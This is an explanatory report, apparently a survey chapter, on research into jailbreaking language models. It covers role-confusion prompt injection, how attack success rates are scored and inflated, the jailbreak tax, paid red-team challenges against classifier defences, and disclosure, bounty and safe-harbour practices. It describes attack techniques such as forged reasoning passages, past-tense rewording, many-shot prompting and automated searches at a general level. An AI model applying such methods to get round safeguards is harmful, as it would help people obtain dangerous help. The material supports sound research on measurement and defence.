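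The best evidence for a shared cause comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison summarises. Chat systems mark each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or the model itself, but the paper found that models rely more on a text's style than on these marks. Some models complied with a forbidden request when the user added a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Rewriting such passages in a different style, with the same meaning, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. This jailbreak exploited the weakness behind prompt injection, which is a failure to recognise who is speaking.

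Attackers can also use the same tools for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including some against jailbreaks and some against injections, and similar automated searches defeated both kinds. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 100% against Circuit Breaker, which is meant to stop harmful output, and from 28% to 99% against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model will not follow instructions in it.

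These are good reasons to study the attacks together, but role confusion doesn't explain every jailbreak. When someone asks in the past tense how people used to make a weapon, the model correctly treats the request as the user's and still answers it. In the GitHub case, a model with perfect refusal training could still have published the private plans. Someone testing an agent therefore has to try both attacks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that they often compound, since a hijacked agent may then use its tools unsafely.

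## When does a jailbreak attempt count as a success?

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate (ASR), which sounds like the share of attacks that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out that it is usually the share of harmful requests that researchers got a model to answer, however many attacks that took. As a formula:

ASR = (1/n) Σ_i max_k J(L(τ_k(P_i)), P_i)

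P_1 to P_n are the harmful requests, τ_k is the k-th attempt at disguising one, and L is the system under test. J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Taking the maximum means that a request counts as a success if any attempt at it works. If researchers try three requests ten times each and succeed once on two of them, the ASR is 67%, though only 2 of the 30 attempts worked.

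Researchers choose the requests, the number of tries, the judge and the system, and each choice can change the rate a great deal.

### Which requests, and which system?

A badly chosen set of requests can produce a high success rate even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% succeeded without any disguise. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy, yet the earlier study treated its high success rate on politics as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Shen and colleagues' questions about political lobbying had the same problem.

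A commercial product includes more than a model, so an attack's success can depend on the rest of the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent the same sample of attack prompts to several versions of an Anthropic system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and about 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier that checks prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second that checks answers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% seems low for a model that was never trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think this is because attackers had often changed the meaning of the question while trying to get past the classifiers.

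### The same hundred answers, scored three ways

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 disguised requests and gets one answer to each. The model refuses 40. Another 25 answers are off topic or address a harmless version of the question. The remaining 35 contain material that the developer's policy forbids, but 23 of those are too vague or inaccurate to help anyone.

The attack success rate is 60% if any answer without a refusal counts, 35% if the answer must be harmful, and 12% if it must also be useful. The fluent but useless answer from the first section would probably count under the first two rules but not the third.

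Published studies differ in much the same way. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason they could not reproduce some of the success rates that inventors of jailbreaks had reported. Their own standard for MLCommons scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, "enablement" (how much practical help it gives) and "legitimization" (how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable). For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that carries out a harmful request as if it were routine gets a 2 for legitimization, so the useless answer would still count as unsafe.

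### Judges and their mistakes

People can score a few hundred answers, but large tests need an automatic judge. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) reviews the usual kinds. Lists of words or refusal phrases are quick to run and take little compute, but they miss harm that depends on meaning. Small classifiers trained on labelled examples do worse on kinds of text missing from their training data. Large language models are more accurate and flexible, but they usually give only a yes or no, not a measure of how harmful the answer is.

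Three benchmarks from 2024 tried to standardise how researchers measure success. HarmBench offered a common framework for comparing automated attacks and used specially trained classifiers to judge the results. JailbreakBench defined a fixed set of harmful behaviours, required researchers to publish their attack prompts, and used a language model to label answers safe or unsafe. StrongREJECT argued that such yes-or-no scoring exaggerates success when a model doesn't refuse but gives little useful help, so its judge also rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

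These judges still disagree widely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the results to GPT-4o mini, and discarded the refusals. They then labelled 330 answers by hand, counting a success only if the answer understood the question and dealt with it completely, clearly and on topic. Only 73 of the answers, or 22%, met that standard. These are the results for six earlier judges and their own, with the middle column worked out from the error rates they report:

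| Judge | Answers it called successful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29.1% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judge | 42% | 69.4% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 35% | 80.3% |
| HarmBench, prompted language model | 34% | 79.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard with a list of refusal phrases | 0% | 77.9% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97.3% |

The attack success rate (ASR) for the same answers could therefore range from 0% to 92%, depending on the method used to judge them. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a method detects successes. The Llama Guard method detected none of them but was still 77.9% accurate, because most of the answers were failures.

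JailMeter first extracts the parts of an answer that are relevant to the original question and discards the irrelevant text the jailbreak added. This seems to help, since a version without this step was only 87.9% accurate. But Huang and colleagues wrote the labelling rule themselves and built JailMeter to apply it, so the earlier judges scored lower partly because they used a different definition. The rule also doesn't require an answer to be correct.

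Jiang and colleagues doubt that a single rule for success can work for every kind of harm. Accuracy matters a lot in instructions for a violent crime, but hardly at all in hate speech, where the text itself does the harm. They therefore use different criteria for 14 kinds of request. This is sensible, but it makes the overall attack success rate an average of results judged by different criteria.

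### How a judge can favour one model

A judge's mistakes would matter less if they affected every model equally. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they don't. If α is the true success rate, the expected result is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that are equally unsafe, with α = 0.5. On one, the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the ASR is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet one looks much safer.

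Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Some jailbreaks can also lead to judging errors, because they confuse the model into producing nonsense, which judges may count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak, which few studies do.

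Maple and colleagues do publish their judge's overall error rates, which are high. On a set of answers labelled by people, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made mistakes that often in the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would get an unsafe rate of about 38%. The benchmark's overall rates, given in the first section, were both below 20%, so the judge must have made mistakes less often there, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. Researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

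### A 2% chance, a hundred times

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87

One researcher could report an attack success rate of 2% and another 87% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right if the second allowed the attacker many more attempts.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of success on each try. Suppose instead that two requests in a hundred always succeed and the other 98 never do. The average success rate for a single try is still 2%, but it stays at 2% even after a hundred tries at each request. A defender therefore can't use the single-try rate alone to predict how often someone who keeps trying will succeed.

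Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one jailbreak method 392 tries at each request and another only one. The comparison reported that the first method, which changes a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests, while the second, an older method that searches for strings of characters, succeeded on 31%. With 392 tries, even a method that has a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

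They then tested how much repetition could achieve without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choices turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and the 160 requests included the question about dating apps, so the 83% probably overstates the danger. Even so, researchers who allow a new jailbreak 50 tries should show that it succeeds more often than asking the plain question 50 times.

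### What a disguise does to the answer

Whether a harmful answer is any good is hard to test, because the judge would need to know how to carry out the crime. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to decline questions about maths or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as

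JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions that it did answer.

The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 93.9% of school maths problems right. A jailbreak called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, had a tax of about 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little, but it got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across all the jailbreaks, how often one worked was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

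Simply telling the model to disregard its instruction to refuse did not lower its accuracy, so the loss came from the jailbreaks and not from teaching the model to refuse. The loss was no smaller on a larger model, and it didn't grow consistently as the maths got harder.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusal training. They reworded maths problems to be about topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, and the model refused most of them. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on versions of the problems about unicorns and magic potions.

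Huang and colleagues object that maths and biology questions may not resemble what a malicious user would ask. The worry is reasonable, but a test on real weapons questions would need an answer key that nobody wants to publish. A more recent result suggests that jailbreaks also make newer models less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

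Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the gap between those two results that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers less. A useless answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Fixed requests and agreed labels

NLP researchers usually test models on a fixed set of requests and report how well people agree on the labels. Using the same requests lets them compare different models, or check whether a new version has improved. The MLCommons benchmark also measures the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's results on plain requests and on disguised ones.

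The gap varies a lot by subject. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The unsafe share seems to rise most on subjects where models are normally strictest, because there are more refusals to get past. But the samples are small. With 24 requests per subject and eight models, 1.56% is three answers out of 192.

Maple and colleagues also chose requests for which a jailbreak could make a difference. They kept requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and preferred those that most of the models had handled safely. This makes the effect of a disguise easier to see, but it also means a company can learn little about ordinary use from the rates for plain requests.

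People who agree on whether an answer is unsafe may still disagree about why. Nine reviewers labelled 40 answers for MLCommons, and their agreement score was 0.88 on whether each answer was unsafe but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scales underlying that verdict. A single person labelled the other 819 answers, so nobody knows whether reviewers would have agreed as well on those.

A fixed test can't show what happens when someone invents a new attack. If its prompts are public, it also becomes less informative over time, because developers can train their models on them. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason, and to avoid helping attackers. But outsiders then can't check the results without MLCommons's permission, a problem JailbreakBench tried to solve by publishing everything.

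### Adaptive attacks with a stated budget

Security researchers prefer adaptive attacks, with stated limits on the attacker's knowledge and resources. These attacks test whether a defence survives an opponent who has studied it. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed this test.

How the attacker searches can matter as much as the size of the budget. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which unblock many harmful requests instead of just one. On the two susceptible models, an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as a random search. The expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3, and these were gone in Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had as many or more in every other area, and the random search found more on it overall than on Grok 4.3.

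A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the defence works, since a better attacker might have succeeded with the same budget. It is also hard to rank defences by these results, because when researchers tailor a different attack to each defence, a gap between two success rates may only mean that they thought of a better attack on one of them. Adaptive attacks also aren't designed to measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers by accident.

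### Counting the hours

Some AI companies and government testers measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed help at many steps, and couldn't tell whether the answers were right. A universal jailbreak would get them detailed answers at every step. Without one, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have only a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten.

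Anthropic's defence used one classifier to check the user's prompts and another to check the model's answers. The company trained both on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It then invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, to attack a prototype. About 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score from an automatic grader was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

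Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the model, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and no report contained more than five answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

That result is impressive for a system that people were paid to break, but the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The most successful participants also relied mostly on exploiting weaknesses in the grading, either by making the questions sound harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points for loosely related detail. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading was the weakest part of the system. They then built a more practical version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected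 model.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, because the grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week. In ordinary use, a company might also have noticed and banned them.

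Testers found one universal jailbreak in the public test and none in the earlier one, which is too small a difference to show which system was stronger. The counts in Cunningham and colleagues' later tests are also small. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older design, and two in 226,000 against a newer design whose classifier reads each answer together with the prompt. The rate per query fell by about half, but one more discovery would have removed much of that improvement.

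No participant in the rewards programme found a universal jailbreak for a version of the newer design that needs less compute, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak for the final system, which flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some kinds of request. According to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute could still get past the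 safeguards of every system it tested.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. That is the time one professional team took to succeed, whereas Anthropic's 3,700 hours is the total for 339 people, most of whom failed, and doesn't show how long the winners took. The two figures therefore don't show that one product was hundreds of times weaker than the other.

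The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company that heavily protects one subject can therefore report many hours and still have a product that is easy to jailbreak for fraud.

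Expert hours reflect the effort a real attacker would need better than a percentage does. They don't measure how often a typical user gets a harmful answer, or how much capability a successful attacker would gain. They are also hard to reproduce, since another team may be more skilled or luckier. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, testers will need to report how many queries and how much computing it used, as well as the hours people spent.

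## What do people do with a jailbreak once they have found one?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it privately to the developer, or keep the details secret. Users posted most of the early ones on social media, sometimes within hours of a model's release. Academic researchers had other habits, and they still disagree about how much to reveal and whom to tell first.

### The people who posted the first ones

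The interview study by Inie and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, describes these early jailbreakers in detail. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video calls, almost an hour per person, and asked people to attack a model while sharing their screen. They used grounded theory, which builds a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. Two of the researchers, later joined by one of the interviewees, marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags and sorted the tags into categories such as motives and community.

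Besides the curiosity, fun and worry about harm described in the first section, some of the 28 wanted attention or work. One had written a post that 100,000 people saw, and another hoped somebody would hire them to jailbreak models. A third wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control.

They learned mostly from each other. One person thought the activity consisted of about a dozen people on Twitter reworking each other's ideas. They were careful to credit whoever had thought of a trick first. Even professional red teamers collected techniques from Twitter. Most people kept no orderly record of their prompts, so the group's knowledge was scattered across screenshots and chat channels. Only one person reported being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once.

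They had no common definition of what they were doing. Six people called it prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking. At least 18 other terms came up, including "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as open and non-malicious, but this partly reflects whom they interviewed. They recruited from public forums, where they were unlikely to meet anyone who kept jailbreaks secret to commit fraud. They also acknowledge that interviewees would probably not have told them about crimes.

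Academic researchers then built on the hobbyists' posts and adopted some of their labels. For the JailbreakHub collection, Shen and colleagues counted every prompt on the prompt-sharing website JailbreakChat as a jailbreak, along with every prompt that users of another site, FlowGPT, had tagged as one. What counts as a jailbreak in much of this well-known dataset therefore depends on what the websites' users meant by the word.

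### Publish, report or withhold

The main reason to publish prompts is that other researchers can't check a result without them. Defenders can also use them to test filters. Shen and colleagues released their code and an anonymised dataset, arguing that raising awareness mattered more than the risk of misuse. They also reported their findings to OpenAI, three other organisations that develop or host models, and FlowGPT. Of the five, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper, although they write that FlowGPT's security team was looking into it.

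Researchers can report a jailbreak privately and also publish it. One team contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, before submitting *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), and provided prompt templates so that others could reproduce the attack.

A second common practice is to report the jailbreak privately and delay publication until the developer has had time to respond. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a frustrating attempt to do this. The researchers sent OpenAI a report through a web form in May 2026 and a full transcript through its support team, who thanked them and passed it on. They also emailed safety researchers at addresses listed on Anthropic's papers, and one replied. They held back their findings to give the companies more time, noting that such attacks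 are "inherently complex to fix".

Other researchers withhold their prompts indefinitely. *ADVERSA* (2026) omits the exact wording of successful attacks because it could help an attacker without adding much to the research, though researchers can request it. Its author didn't notify any developers because the general techniques were already public. That is a reasonable argument against a long embargo, but a weaker one against notifying developers, who may know about a technique without knowing that it still works on their latest model.

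When the method is public, withholding prompts also protects less than it seems to. *REPRO* (2026) withholds most of the attacks it found but releases the program that found them and its library of strategies. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working code, so a paper released without code may still be enough to recreate an attack. Its stated purpose is to make tests reproducible, but it acknowledges that it may also make misuse easier.

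Researchers can also easily treat secrecy as a complete answer to the risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers in a neighbouring field, AI agents that carry out hacking. Half released their code or prompts. For the other half, withholding them was the only concrete countermeasure the survey found.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Security researchers spent decades arguing with software companies about when to publish flaws, and coordinated disclosure was the compromise. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped researchers and companies with this since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and its longer *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divide the process into steps:

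1. A researcher discovers a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
3. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is compared with others.
4. The company develops a remedy, ideally a software patch, and tests it.
5. The researcher, company or coordinator tells the public about the flaw and the remedy.
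6. They encourage users to install the patch.

The researcher normally keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This gives the company time to protect its customers, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report.

The last step is easier for a chatbot than for most software, because the company can change the model on its own servers and every customer gets the new version. It is much harder for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have.

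### Where jailbreaks fit badly

A single jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and the researcher has to tell each of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that each asked for different information. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and there were often several places to report it. Many of these researchers had not known that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

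The second difficulty is that a patch may stop only the reported prompts. OpenAI's 2023 fix for old jailbreaks, for example, failed once Shen and colleagues changed a few words in the prompts. So even if the developer has put a fix in place by the time a researcher publishes after 90 days, readers may still be able to get past it.

Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The past-tense jailbreak supports both sides, since extra training examples stopped it on one model but it still worked on others long after the paper came out. Publishing a fix doesn't by itself ensure that developers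 will adopt it.

The third difficulty is that the developer may not agree that there is a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Fourteen mentioned prompt injection, and 10 of those accepted reports of it, as did all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data. These numbers are small, but companies seem readier to act when an attack harms their own customers.

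Google gave this reason explicitly, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about a chatbot that is rude to the person who provoked it. The argument is good for rude replies but weak for help with a weapon, which puts people outside the conversation at risk. Other companies told researchers that the behaviour was expected, that it had no measurable effect on security, or that they could not reproduce it reliably.

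### Paid programmes and their conditions

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's programme excludes jailbreaks but pays for attacks that change a victim's account or steal data. Google encourages people to report harmful answers through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this. The thumbs-down button they found gave no acknowledgement, and they had no way to describe the method behind the answer.

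OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks, such as one that only obtains information anyone could find with a search engine. It would therefore probably reject a report about the fluent but useless answer described in the first section. For jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI (2026) has a separate private programme, which since July has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. To take part, applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

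According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings, and under Anthropic's, participants may not discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement. They accept that a company needs some secrecy while it works on a fix, but object that these agreements have no end date and may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. They also point out that each company grades the reports itself, usually by unpublished rules, and has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor.

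A researcher who refuses these terms may find no one to report a jailbreak to. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply. Publishing such a jailbreak would be dangerous, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report them, someone might sell one on the black market.

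### Protecting people who test in good faith

Researchers may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because finding it broke the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Its co-authors include Yong and Zeng, who led the translation and persuasion studies. Companies could also sue researchers under two US laws, one on unauthorised access to computers and the other on getting around technical protections on copyrighted work.

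They ask companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for the agreed period and avoid other people's data. So that companies are not the only judges of good faith, universities or non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals afterwards.

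Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the proposal bases protection on how someone behaved, which a court can examine later, and does not cover crimes. This works better for lawsuits than for suspended accounts, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone who is asking about nerve agents. Longpre and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell researchers from attackers cheaply, which is why they want outside institutions to help. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still considered its scope somewhat unclear.

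### One report for everyone affected

Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports in 2025, along with a centre to coordinate disclosure between companies. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes their plans for a prototype website. FLARE-AI, which followed in 2026, is a form that can send one report to several developers and other organisations. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people about it from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while developers wanted details such as the exact model version and whether someone had used the website or another product. The form therefore has only six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers.

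FLARE-AI also avoids the argument over whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability by accepting any "flaw", meaning conditions that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The useless answer would qualify if the developer's policy forbade it, though a reviewer might still give it low priority.

When the tool came out in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Reports can go to CERT/CC, where experts will review each one and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

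Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward from a fund that developers supply. It would also publish figures on how long each company took to fix its models. In the meantime, they want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place.

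Both writers find and report jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They therefore know the problem well, but mainly from the finder's side. Their plan would also store working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one clearinghouse, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some reports may go unanswered because companies fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone sue its developer for negligence. They have no direct evidence of this motive, and an understaffed safety team would explain the silence equally well. If they are right, though, a better form will not be enough to get companies to reply.

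## Where is jailbreak research published, and who cites whom?

Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. Each conference has its own readers, reviewers and rules. Companies and individuals have also posted some well-known jailbreak work online without putting it through a conference.

### What each venue is looking for

Security researchers pay most attention to four conferences: USENIX Security, CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 13,000 papers from these and seven other security venues, and found that papers at top-ranked conferences and papers on popular topics tend to get more citations.

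Jailbreak papers ranked first and third in mid-2025 in TU Berlin's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, which ranks papers from leading security conferences by their citations relative to other papers of the same year. The study of shared jailbreak prompts by Shen and colleagues was first, with 699 citations, about 91 times the average for 2024. MASTERKEY was third, with 397. The first result is somewhat inflated because the ranking treats the study as a 2024 paper, although it had been online since 2023.

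USENIX Security lists jailbreaks among the attacks it covers, but requires machine learning papers to be relevant to computer security researchers. It rejects papers outside that scope without a full review. A study of how verb tense affects refusals might therefore have a better chance at an ACL conference, where reviewers are used to questions about wording. Work on how training creates or removes a weakness usually appears at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

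These conferences also seem to differ in how much defence research they publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and sorted the papers they cite into attacks and defences. The surveys came from USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. These are the ratios for eight conferences:

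| Conference | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

The ratios cover AI security in general, not just jailbreaks, and include only papers that the surveys cite. The computer vision conference ECCV had 17 attack papers for each defence paper, a far higher ratio than at any of the security conferences, so the ratios don't fit a simple division in which security researchers attack and machine learning researchers defend.

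Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack only has to work once, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attackers on many models. Xu and colleagues explain the shortage of jailbreak defences similarly. This explains why there are more attacks than defences overall, but not why conferences differ. Security reviewers may be harder on defences because they have seen so many fail against adaptive attacks. A new way to fine-tune a model is also an obvious subject for a machine learning conference, and Xu and colleagues note that fine-tuning is one of the most common jailbreak defences.

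Research on the same jailbreak could suit several venues. A researcher might test the jailbreak in ten languages for an ACL conference, or against a product's filters for USENIX Security. An alignment researcher might post the result on the Alignment Forum within a week of finding it, without submitting to a conference.

### Rules on ethics, code and review

Security conferences have been working out how to handle ethics for more than a decade. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 calls for papers from the four main conferences and interviewed 20 security researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and CCS and IEEE S&P in 2017.

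Several interviewees connected the later, stricter rules to a paper that IEEE S&P accepted in 2021. The researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking its maintainers. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. When a reviewer flags a paper, a committee member reads it, questions the authors and makes a recommendation, but the conference's chairs decide. CCS leaves ethical problems to the chairs responsible for each subject area.

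USENIX Security went further in 2025 and required every paper to have an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20% of first-round papers, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees worried that too many rules would lead authors to treat ethics as a formality, for example by having a language model write the section. For 2027, USENIX only recommends an ethics appendix, but reviewers will still assess every paper's ethics and may reject a paper on those grounds.

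USENIX has stricter rules on code and data. Each submission must explain how to get the materials behind its results, and USENIX accepts a paper only on condition that the authors publish everything they safely can. Authors may withhold material that attackers could misuse, but USENIX asks them to show it to the reviewers if at all possible. This suits jailbreak research because reviewers can check that a prompt works without it being made public.

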